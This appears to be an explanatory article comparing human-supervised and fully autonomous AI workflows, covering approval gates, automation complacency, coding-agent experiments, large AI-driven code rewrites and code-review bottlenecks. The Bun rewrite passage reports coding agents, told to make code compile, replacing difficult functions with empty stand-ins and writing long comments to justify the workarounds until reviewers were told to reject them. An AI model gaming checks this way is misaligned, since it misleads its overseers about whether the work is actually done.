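# Human-supervised and fully autonomous AI workflows compared on real tasks

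## Copilots, approval gates and unattended agents

In a human-supervised AI workflow, a person directs, approves, watches or reviews the system's work. In a fully autonomous workflow, the system completes a task by itself and the result takes effect before anyone has checked it. The same AI model can work either way, or in several ways in between, so an organisation that adopts one has to decide how much its staff will still do, whether the model is used for customer refunds, software changes, hiring, medical images or cars.

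Most of the systems discussed here are agents. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a handbook for product teams, defines an agent as a system that independently accomplishes tasks on a user's behalf. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language, chooses each step and uses software tools to look up records, send messages or move money. A *configuration* is the division of work and authority between a person and an AI system on a task. A *checkpoint* is any point at which a person must or may inspect, approve, correct or stop the system's work.

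### One refund in five configurations

A customer writes to an online shop that a pair of $80 headphones arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop has to read the message, find the order, check it against the refund policy, send the money and write a reply.

An *assistant*, or copilot, makes suggestions, and an employee decides on and carries out each step. The model might summarise the complaint, find the relevant policy clause and draft the reply, but the employee sends the refund through the payment system.

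An *approval-gated agent* carries out the steps itself but must wait for a person's consent before some or all of them. *Set up two-party approvals*, a manual page from the payments company Stripe, describes a commercial example. By default, when software tries to issue a refund using an access key that marks it as an AI agent, Stripe holds the refund and asks a designated reviewer to approve it. If the reviewer approves, the refund goes through automatically. A denied request changes nothing, and an unanswered one expires after 14 days. The shop can limit the rule to refunds above a certain amount or delete it.

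A *supervised agent* acts without asking while a person watches and can take over. If a shop's agent handles refunds, it sends the money as soon as it reaches that step. An employee watching the conversation can interrupt, but has to notice a mistake before the money is sent. Otherwise, the shop has to ask the customer to pay it back. The agent may also hand the task to a person partway through, which is called an *escalation*. OpenAI recommends escalating when the agent repeatedly fails to understand what a customer wants, and before risky actions such as large refunds.

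An *unattended agent* works from assignment to result with no person watching. For example, it might go through the night's requests and leave a list of proposed refunds for a manager to read in the morning before any money moves. This is close to an approval gate, because a refund has only one step that matters much. Software work differs more from an approval gate because the reviewer sees hours of finished work at once, usually as a *pull request*, a proposed change to a software project that someone must review before it becomes part of the product. An unattended agent is *fully autonomous* when its result takes effect without any such review. In the refund example, the agent would send the money overnight, and the shop would discover a mistake only later from its accounts, if at all.

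| Configuration | Who sends the refund | Who can stop it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant (copilot) | Employee | Employee, at every step |
| Approval-gated agent | Agent, after consent | Reviewer, before the payment |
| Supervised agent | Agent | Employee on watch, if quick enough |
| Unattended agent, with review | Agent, after the review | Manager, once the work is complete |
| Fully autonomous agent | Agent | Nobody; the shop can only correct it afterwards |

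The same model can fall in different rows of this table, depending on how it is set up. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. Even a very capable agent, they say, has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, lets the user switch between modes during a session. In manual mode it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Another setting skips nearly all checks.

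Engineers have ranked such arrangements for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment to the car industry's levels of driving automation. Feng and colleagues name their own five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The operator has an assistant, and the approver has something like an approval-gated agent. But a user who can take control at any moment is a collaborator on their scale, two levels below the approver, whereas the table above places the supervised agent after the approval-gated one. No single ordering from more human involvement to less will suit every case, because an agent that pauses for one large payment a week takes up much less of a person's day than an agent that someone watches continuously.

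*Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) separates a human *in* the loop, who takes part in each decision, from a human *on* the loop, who monitors and intervenes when something goes wrong. Under those definitions, assistants and strict approval gates would have a human in the loop, and supervised agents would have a human on the loop. In practice, people use "human in the loop" for all of these, and also for workers whose feedback trains the model.

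### What automation leaves to people

The table records who can stop a refund, but not whether that person will do so in time. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic treatment of that problem, and it discusses industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system, but succeed only with the tasks they know how to automate. The operator is left with the rest, mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and automation makes both harder.

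Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from 1950, held that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Having the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, the operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, because the plant installed it to decide faster than a person and weigh more factors. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

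Operators who mostly monitor a plant find it hard to take over because they lack practice. Physical skills fade without use, and so does knowledge that a person seldom has to recall, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. This operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get it. Yet operators have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than average. The first automated plants could draw on operators who had once run them manually, but later generations would not have that experience. Bainbridge therefore called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the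 greatest investment in training people.

Bainbridge was reasoning about physical processes that can run out of control in seconds, and conceded that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A manager reading a list of refunds in the morning has the time that a plant operator lacks. The argument therefore applies most strongly to supervised agents, especially cars, and less to reviews that a person can do at leisure. But people lose skill even when the work is slow, and an employee who has not decided a refund case for a year will be a weaker judge of the agent's decisions, however long there is to read them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's irony to today's agents and add that the person overseeing the agent is usually also its user, who has a task to finish and has to judge a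 stream of intermediate steps that the agent produces faster than anyone can properly review.

Later research describes two ways such checks fail. *Automation complacency* is watching a generally reliable system too loosely to catch its errors. For example, an employee with several chats open does not notice the agent refunding the same order twice. *Automation bias* is accepting a system's guidance and no longer looking for other evidence, as when a reviewer reads "eligible under the policy" and approves without opening the order. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a paper on medical AI, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has usually been right, they are handling several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over.

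The research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) describes complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects, with attention central to both. Both occur in experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. This limits one of Bainbridge's remedies, which is practice on simulators and regular manual control. Such practice may well preserve operators' skill to take over, but they still have to notice when they need to.

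### Four outcomes

The evidence on these configurations covers four measures. *Throughput* is the amount of finished work per unit of time or per worker, here the number of refunds the shop settles. *Quality* here means whether the decisions follow the policy and the replies make sense. *Human time* is the time people still spend on the work, including reading, approving and correcting. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) argues for counting this alongside the quality of the result, since a system that needs constant help has a limited effect however good its output. The *cost of errors that get through* depends on how many errors the AI makes, how much each one costs, and the *detection rate*, the share of errors that a checkpoint catches.

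These can move in opposite directions, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 refunds a day and pays 20 customers who were owed nothing, 19 of them $80 each and one $5,000. Without an approval gate, the shop loses $6,520 a day and spends no staff time. If employees approve every refund, at a minute apiece, they spend nearly 17 hours a day on it, and the agent can work no faster than they do. If they catch 15 of the 20 errors, including the large one, the loss falls to $400. If only refunds above $500 need approval, and there are ten of these a day, staff time drops to ten minutes, and the loss is $1,520 provided the reviewer catches the $5,000 mistake. Yet quality, measured as the share of correct decisions, is 98.1 percent, barely above the 98 percent with no gate. The threshold would therefore look nearly worthless in a study that measured only accuracy, while having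 no gate would look best if only staff time were measured.

In practice, the detection rate isn't fixed, because reviewers have less time for each refund when the agent issues more refunds per reviewer. Feng and colleagues also point out that when the material is too complex for the user to follow, intervention may introduce errors that the agent alone would have avoided. Averages can also hide rare failures. According to NASA slides on human factors, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when the automation works and greater problems when it doesn't. A configuration that looks better in every ordinary week can therefore still be the worse choice over ten years because of a rare failure.

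All this makes a single score for "performance" risky. Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, put different outcomes on one scale by dividing each difference between groups by the spread of individual results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) do this in *AutoAnalysis*, but caution that it does not make a gain in speed equivalent to a gain in accuracy for practical decisions. A checkpoint is worth having if catching errors saves more than the delays and staff hours cost, so the outcomes have to stay separate at least until someone can put a price on each.

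### Kinds of evidence and the ideal test

*Randomised workplace experiments* assign employees or cases to configurations by chance during ordinary work, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the configuration. They provide the most persuasive evidence on throughput, but few run long enough to show skills fading.

In *laboratory experiments*, researchers give volunteers set tasks. The researchers know the right answers and can plant errors, so they can directly measure what share of errors the volunteers catch. However, volunteers have less at stake than employees.

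*Benchmark runs* test an AI system on a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method, once alone and once with a person or a second model playing the person. They are cheap to repeat, and boredom does not affect a simulated person's responses.

*Before-and-after studies* compare an organisation's output before and after it adopts a system. They measure work at full scale, but the difference they find also reflects anything else that changed in the same months.

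*Accident and incident records* are often the only source on failures too rare to appear in an experiment. Calculating a failure rate from them also requires a count of how much work went well, and their contents depend on who reports what. Bainbridge complained that some types of error are easier to discover than others and that people disagree about where errors originate.

The ideal test would change only the human role. The shop would randomly assign incoming refund requests to employees with an assistant, to an approval-gated agent, to a supervised agent and to a fully autonomous one, all using the same model and tools, and record the four outcomes for each. Otherwise, it could mistake a better model or an easier batch of requests for a better configuration.

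Some methodological work comes close to this. Feng and colleagues illustrate all five of their levels with a single request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, keeping the model, tools and environment fixed, but they report no measurements. They also propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts the tasks alone and a standby user then gets more involved each round until the agent passes a chosen threshold. This would show the least human help the agent needs to pass, but not whether further help raises or lowers quality, because the rounds stop at the threshold.

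*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) runs the same task at up to five settings, from an agent working alone to a process that a simulated human drives. Each setting also changes the agent's instructions, so the human role is not quite the only difference. Of the eight earlier benchmarks the paper compares with its own, six offered little or no controlled variation in human participation and two offered it in part.

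Most experiments with real people never test the AI by itself. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched for studies that reported the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 met the criteria. The human made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems studied, and only three of the 106 experiments divided the task between human and AI in advance. For their 2026 analysis of generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues collected 1,955 comparisons of people with and without AI, only 171 of which also had a result for the AI alone. These studies provide a good deal of evidence about assistants but very little about agents that act while a person approves or watches.

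## Developers with coding assistants and with coding agents

Programming is one of the few kinds of work in which researchers have given the same people both an assistant and an agent and compared the results. The evidence also goes back further than in most fields, because developers had AI autocomplete years before they had agents.

### One bug, three tools

Suppose the online shop's refund page pays some customers a cent too little because the program rounds discounted prices down. A developer with an autocomplete tool has to find the faulty line alone. When the developer starts typing the correction, the tool suggests the rest, which the developer can accept with one keystroke. The developer then runs the project's tests, small programs that check whether the software still works correctly.

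With a chat assistant, the developer can paste in the customer's complaint and ask where the error might be. The model replies with an explanation and corrected code. The developer puts the code in place, runs the tests and pastes any error message back into the chat. Autocomplete and chat are both assistants because only the developer changes the project.

The developer assigns the complaint to a coding agent. The agent searches the files, reproduces the missing cent, changes the rounding, runs the tests and tries again if one fails. The developer can watch it work or leave it unattended. Afterward, the developer reads the finished change and keeps it, sends it back or throws it away. One product may offer several of these tools. GitHub Copilot began as autocomplete, but GitHub's *Copilot ask, edit, and agent modes* describes a menu that lets a developer switch from asking questions to handing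 over a task.

### The autocomplete trials

The best-known early figure is that GitHub Copilot made developers 55 percent faster. It comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), in which Peng and colleagues timed people writing a small web server in JavaScript. Dubach criticizes the study in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* because only 35 people finished, nobody assessed the quality of their code, and the confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) ran from 21 to 89 percent.

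In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues ran randomised experiments with 4,867 developers in their ordinary jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. They found that an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent. According to MIT Sloan, less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it. Dubach notes that developers with above-median tenure had no significant gain. These trials seemed to show a moderate benefit, mostly for newcomers, but they tested only tools that suggest code.

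### Assistant and agent side by side

Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me?*, ran what they describe as the first controlled study of developers working with coding agents. They recruited 20 students, most of whom had at least three years of professional programming experience. All used GitHub Copilot every week, and none had used an agent. In April and May 2025, each student did two tasks of the same type, spending 40 minutes on one with Copilot and 40 minutes on the other with OpenHands, an open-source agent, in random order. The three task types were fixing a bug in an established project, adding a feature to one, and collecting and analysing data from the web.

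Of the students, 25 percent solved their task with Copilot and 60 percent with the agent. Among those who succeeded, Copilot users spent 25.1 minutes on average and agent users 12.5, not counting the time when the agent was working. With that time included, agent users averaged 27.9 minutes, so they got their results no sooner but spent less than half as much time working themselves. Much of the saving came from chores such as installing the right versions of various programs. Copilot users had to do this before they could run anything, which took one participant about eight minutes, while agent users rarely had to mention it.

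The researchers deliberately picked tasks that existing agents did not solve by themselves, so the 60 percent suggests that the person still contributed a good deal. However, nobody ran OpenHands alone under the same conditions to check. Copilot users could also choose their model, whereas OpenHands always ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the human role was not the only difference between the two. The comparison of times is based on only 17 successful attempts, five with Copilot and 12 with the agent.

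The students reported less mental effort with the agent and said it let them do things they could not have done before, but 55 percent said they understood Copilot's output better. One had to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file. Another got ten files of more than 1,000 lines each and asked whether the code could have been simpler. Overall, the students preferred to keep using Copilot.

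Appelt and Glauben (2026), in *From Assistants to Agents*, came closer to changing only the human role, because both of their conditions used GitHub Copilot. In Ask mode it answers questions, and in Agent mode it carries out the work. They gave 24 developers a task typical for a newcomer to an existing software project. Agent mode cut average completion time by 61.7 percent and workload, as rated by participants on a standard questionnaire, by 57.4 percent. It did not significantly change how often the code was correct, but with so few participants, a modest difference in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed. The experiment therefore gives good evidence of a gain in speed and only weak evidence that quality stayed the same.

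In Chen's experiment, the gain was in correctness, which had a lot of room to improve because the tasks were so hard that most students failed with an assistant. In Appelt and Glauben's, developers finished much sooner, but they also moved from working with the AI to passively supervising it. Appelt and Glauben worry that this encourages over-reliance and erodes skill, as Bainbridge feared for plant operators. The experiment was too short for them to measure any such erosion.

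While an agent works, the developer saves time only if there is something else to do. One of Chen's participants complained of just sitting there. Many developers now start a second agent, and a third, while they wait. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at their own research organisation who regularly do this. The interviewees estimated that they ran several AI sessions at once for 45 percent of their coding. Three sessions were typical. The developers lost track of which session was working on what, and sometimes didn't notice that an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer.

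Long and colleagues then built a planning tool and dashboard for such work and had 16 developers do short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, the developers completed tasks at a 63 percent higher rate and supervised about one more agent at their busiest. They did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting agents. A dashboard can show that an agent needs attention, but the developer still has to work out what the agent has done. Someone supervising four agents watches each of them only a little, so in practice the work is somewhere between supervised and unattended.

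### Agents across whole companies

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, used data from Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, to test whether agents raise the output of real teams. Cursor released an agent in November 2024 and later made it the default. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, Sarkar compared 24 organisations that had access to Cursor with eight that did not, before and after the change. Subtracting the second group's change in output from the first group's removes any trend that affected both, such as a seasonal rush.

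*The productivity impact of coding agents*, by Schulz and published on Cursor's own site, reports that by this measure organisations merged 39 percent more pull requests once the agent became the default. The average pull request had about as many edited lines and files as before, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that teams later reverted did not change significantly. But the comparison group had only eight organisations, and companies that had not adopted Cursor may have differed from its customers in ways that affected their output over those months. The increase also describes whole organisations, where some people used the agent heavily and others hardly at all.

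Sarkar also found that junior developers were more likely to accept autocomplete suggestions, but senior developers were more likely to accept an agent's code, which complicates the idea that AI mainly helps beginners. Schulz suggests that senior developers may give better instructions, pick better-defined tasks or feel more confident judging the result. This doesn't contradict Cui and colleagues outright, because developers who accept more code don't necessarily gain more from it. It is consistent with the change in developers' work from typing a solution to specifying one and recognising whether it is right.

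Other data leave it unclear how much agents add for developers who already have an assistant. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), a study of software repositories, found large gains in output only where the agent was the first AI tool to appear in the project. Gains were small or short-lived in repositories that already had an AI assistant. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which draws on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, puts the cumulative rise in commits, or saved code changes, at 40 percent with autocomplete, 140 percent once interactive agents are added and 180 percent with autonomous agents, though the increase in finished software is far smaller. Most of the rise in commits came with the move from autocomplete to interactive agents, and adding autonomous agents increased commits by about another sixth.

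### The METR trials

Appelt and Glauben gave every participant some kind of AI, as did Chen and colleagues, so their experiments cannot show whether developers would have done better without it. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has published two rounds of experiments on that question.

The first study ran from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects, and each chose tasks from their own to-do list that would take an hour or two. The developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task, and the developers recorded the time they spent. Across 246 tasks, work took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster.

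METR let developers choose whether to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed. Developers who could tell when the tools were a waste of time would have worked without them and been no slower, so the slowdown suggests that these developers could not tell. This makes the gap between their estimates and the measured effect at least as important as the slowdown, whose confidence interval ran from a trivial 2 percent to 39 percent. The gap also casts doubt on every study that relies on developers' own estimates.

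The participants knew their projects extremely well, so the AI had less to add than it did for Chen's students, who were working on unfamiliar code. They may also have lacked practice with the tools. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* points out that the only participant with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was 38 percent faster with AI, but warns against concluding much from one person. The software engineer Simon Willison also took the trial mainly as evidence of a learning curve.

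METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| METR experiment | Time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
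| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later estimates suggest a gain, but both intervals include no effect. METR considers the estimates unreliable and probably too low, because by then many developers refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, even though METR was paying $50 an hour for work on tasks they chose themselves. The cut from $150 in the first trial probably also discouraged some people. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

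Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With an agent, five take nine hours each and the other five take three, so AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 60, a saving of 40 percent. If the developer keeps the three-hour tasks out of the experiment, METR measures only the other five and finds a saving of 10 percent. Random assignment does not correct this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit. Unfinished tasks add to the problem because they are left out of the average, and one participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

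Agents also made task time harder to measure, because some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent was busy and could not say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" for how much. It is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning AI use by developer rather than by task.

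The newest figures come from a survey METR (2026) conducted between February and April 2026, which asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, how AI affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of the gain in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across three differently worded questions. Looking back, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026.

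AI can increase speed more than value because people change which tasks they do. A researcher might spend an hour using AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand, but would never have bothered to build it without AI. METR (2026) calls this task substitution. In another note, METR (2026) argues that producing much more code barely helps AI research if code is useful only in combination with other work, such as deciding what to test.

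Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public results of the work in two cases, and was confident that both respondents had overstated the gain.

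### Two rewrites and what checked them

In 2026 some developers gave agents jobs far too large for any experiment with volunteers. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one such job. Bun is a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, and its creator moved it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, to make it more reliable. Bun kept crashing or leaking memory because of mistakes that Rust's compiler, the program that turns source code into runnable software, mostly rejects. The old version had 535,496 lines, and Sumner's team could not stop other work for a year to translate them by hand.

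Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate typical patterns of code, had it write the answers down as a guide, and tried the process on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude, running on a pre-release version of the Fable 5 model, then worked in parallel. One copy wrote each piece and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers received only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Bun's existing tests, which contain more than a million assertions about what the software should do, provided a separate check. They worked on both the old and new versions because they are written in a third language.

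For most of the 11 days, Sumner monitored the agents' output and changed the process rather than correcting the code by hand. Early on, the agents overwrote one another's unfinished work, so Sumner banned the commands responsible. Later, when told to get all the code to compile, they began replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers, which were other copies of the model that checked each change, to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours. The agents were thus supervised on a very large scale, with Sumner checking whether the overall process worked. Sumner also read much of the code alongside the original, but not all of the million or so new lines.

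The new version went into the main project once it passed every test on all six supported platforms, with none skipped or deleted. It still contained 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did, all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step sat inside a safety check. Zig always runs such a step, but Rust removes that kind of check, and everything in it, from the version that users receive, so the feature worked while developers were testing it but broke for some users. The new version also fixes 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig release.

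GitHub took a more gradual route when it moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) reports that the move produced 800,000 lines of production code. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, and that GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. Automated tests and human reviewers checked the changes. If the new code was spread evenly, each pull request contained more than 6,000 lines, which is a lot for anyone to read closely.

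*GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that headlines credited the GitHub rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), one engineer did drive most of the work, but with a team's support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Sumner put the AI cost of the Bun rewrite at about $165,000 and guessed that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. GitHub and Anthropic, which acquired Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, both sell the AI used in their rewrites.

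Neither case has a control group, because no second team rewrote the same software by hand. The only comparison is with an engineer's estimate, and METR's first trial showed that such estimates can be far off even for a task of an hour or two. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, points out that even an accurate estimate of the time engineers would need to reproduce the agents' output overstates the gain, because without AI they would build less or build something else. Sumner, for example, says the realistic alternative without AI was to leave Bun in Zig and keep fixing its bugs one by one.

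Translating a program is also unusually easy to check, because the old version defines the correct behaviour. In Bun's case, a large collection of tests did too. A developer adding a new feature has to decide what it should do before a person or an AI can test it.

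## Human code review between agents and released software

After a change passes its tests, several steps remain before customers get it. To fix the missing cent on the shop's refund page, a developer saves the edited lines as a commit and opens a pull request, which a colleague approves or sends back. Someone then merges the approved change into the main version of the project, and the team eventually packages merged changes into a *release*, a numbered version that users can install. An unattended agent can do everything up to opening the pull request, but people usually decide what to merge and when to release it.

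### What happens to the extra code

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured how AI changed output at each of these stages. They combined public records from GitHub, where developers store and share code, with confidential Microsoft data on who used GitHub Copilot. The three generations of tools were autocomplete (the 2022 version of Copilot), interactive agents that a developer supervises, such as Claude Code, and autonomous agents that work unattended and return a pull request.

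Developers often adopt a new tool at the start of a busy spell, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the tool's effect. The economists matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who never adopted the tool and who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They went back a year because many developers use AI without leaving a public trace, and because those who still avoided it in 2025 may have been less active in general. The table shows the estimated gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, relative to each developer's earlier output. For autonomous agents, it includes only the agents' own output.

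| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | No estimate |

Adding up the commits row gives the cumulative gain of about 180 percent. The same sum for releases is only about 30 percent, and it excludes autonomous agents because they cannot publish a release themselves. The economists did not estimate a release effect for these agents, so the data do not show how much of the agents' work reached users.

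Press accounts often misreport the 741 percent figure, which applies to agents that a developer supervises. Hyrax's *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026) attributes it to autonomous agents. Quartz (2026) describes the middle generation as conversational assistants, although the economists did not analyse chatbots as a category.

The percentages are also averages over developers, and the least active developers gained the most. With interactive agents, the least active quarter raised their commits by 217 percent and the most active quarter by 62 percent. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55 percent, but together they produce only 11 percent more. So an average gain of 180 percent per adopter does not mean that adopters together produced 180 percent more.

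The number of releases is a rough measure of what users get, because a team that publishes a new version every month can put twice as much into each one without changing the count. The estimates also vary by product, from 29 percent for Claude Code to close to zero, with wide margins of error, for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex. As a further check, the economists looked at four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The data cannot show whether the extra apps are worse or users need longer to find them.

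Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, cites what appears to be a later version of the paper, covering more than 500,000 developers. The article gives larger gains in commits (240 percent) and projects (80 percent), but the gain in releases is still 30 percent.

### Why twice the code is not twice the software

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with effort at that stage. Review, for example, combines pull requests with reviewers' hours. The effect of additional pull requests on the output of review depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, extra code is useless without extra review. Above one, plentiful code can largely make up for scarce review. Demirer and colleagues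 estimate the elasticity at 0.25, close to the case where extra code is useless without extra review.

Suppose the earlier stage delivers *A* times as much as before and human effort stays the same. The output of the next stage then grows by the factor

[θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity, and θ is how heavily the stage depends on incoming work rather than effort. When σ is 0.25, ρ is −3.

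In an invented example, θ is one half and agents double the number of pull requests. Two to the power of −3 is one eighth, so the bracket comes to 0.5625 and the factor to 1.21, which means the team merges 21 percent more changes. If preparing a release works the same way, those extra merges lead to only 9 percent more released software. Ten times as many pull requests would raise merges by 26 percent, and even an unlimited supply would not raise them further. If pull requests and review capacity both doubled, merges would double.

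A tool that enters the development process later loses less of its gain before release. This fits the figures for autonomous agents, which open pull requests themselves and increased the number of pull requests by more than twice as much as they increased the number of commits.

The economists inferred the elasticity from how quickly the gains shrink, without observing any code review, so anything else that shrinks the gains also lowers the estimate. For example, agents may use more lines than a person would for the same job, and some projects may be hobbies that nobody meant to release. The model also assumes that an agent's output is worth nothing until a person has reviewed it, unless the agent is so good that review is unnecessary. It cannot show which case is closer to the truth, because it doesn't measure the quality of the drafts.

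### Review inside companies

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data on the reviews themselves from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The data covered 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. This comparison works only if the groups would have changed in similar ways without the tools. To support that assumption, they point out that firms vary widely in how long they take over security checks, legal approval and pilots, for reasons that plausibly have little to do with how fast they are growing.

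Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30 percent, commits by 20 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. But the number of issues resolved in Jira, a program for tracking tasks, did not rise significantly, and their estimates ruled out an increase of more than 12 percent. An issue counts as resolved once its code is in use. Engineers might have been taking on bigger issues, so Chen and Stratton also used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change.

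Meanwhile, according to Pipeline Mag, average review time rose by 49 percent, comments per pull request rose by 35 percent, and the share of pull requests with requested changes rose from 13 percent to about 25 percent. The pull requests were no larger than before.

Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a revision that Chen and Stratton released in November. It covers 655 firms and adds five months of data, up to August 2026. In the revised estimates, lines of code rise by 44 percent, pull requests by 36 percent, and the time from submission to approval by 56 percent. Resolved issues rise by 14 percent, which Chen and Stratton call borderline. The August version had ruled out even a slightly smaller rise, so agents may add something to finished work at these firms after all, though much less than they add to code. Chen and Stratton also estimate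 that firms moved people from writing code to reviewing it, with coding labour down 23 percent and review labour up 43 percent.

The gap has several explanations. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI changes the quality of drafts as well as their number, and worse drafts each need more review. This fits the finding that reviewers asked for changes nearly twice as often even though pull requests stayed about the same size. Stricter rules could have the same effect without any decline in the code. A junior engineer interviewed by Chen and Stratton said the company began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages.

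Jellyfish, discussing a preliminary version of the paper, offered other possible reasons why finished work stayed flat. Planning, design or testing may be the slowest step, engineers may spend the time they save on tests and old problems, and cautious firms may use AI mainly for low-risk work. It may also be too early to see the benefit. But only extra scrutiny or worse drafts would easily explain why reviewers started sending more work back.

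### Agents' pull requests in open-source projects

Open-source projects allow a more direct comparison of agents' drafts with people's, because anyone can see which changes the maintainers, who run the project, accept. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), maintainers merged 83.8 percent of agent-assisted pull requests and 91.0 percent of human ones. Review times and the amount of revision were similar for both.

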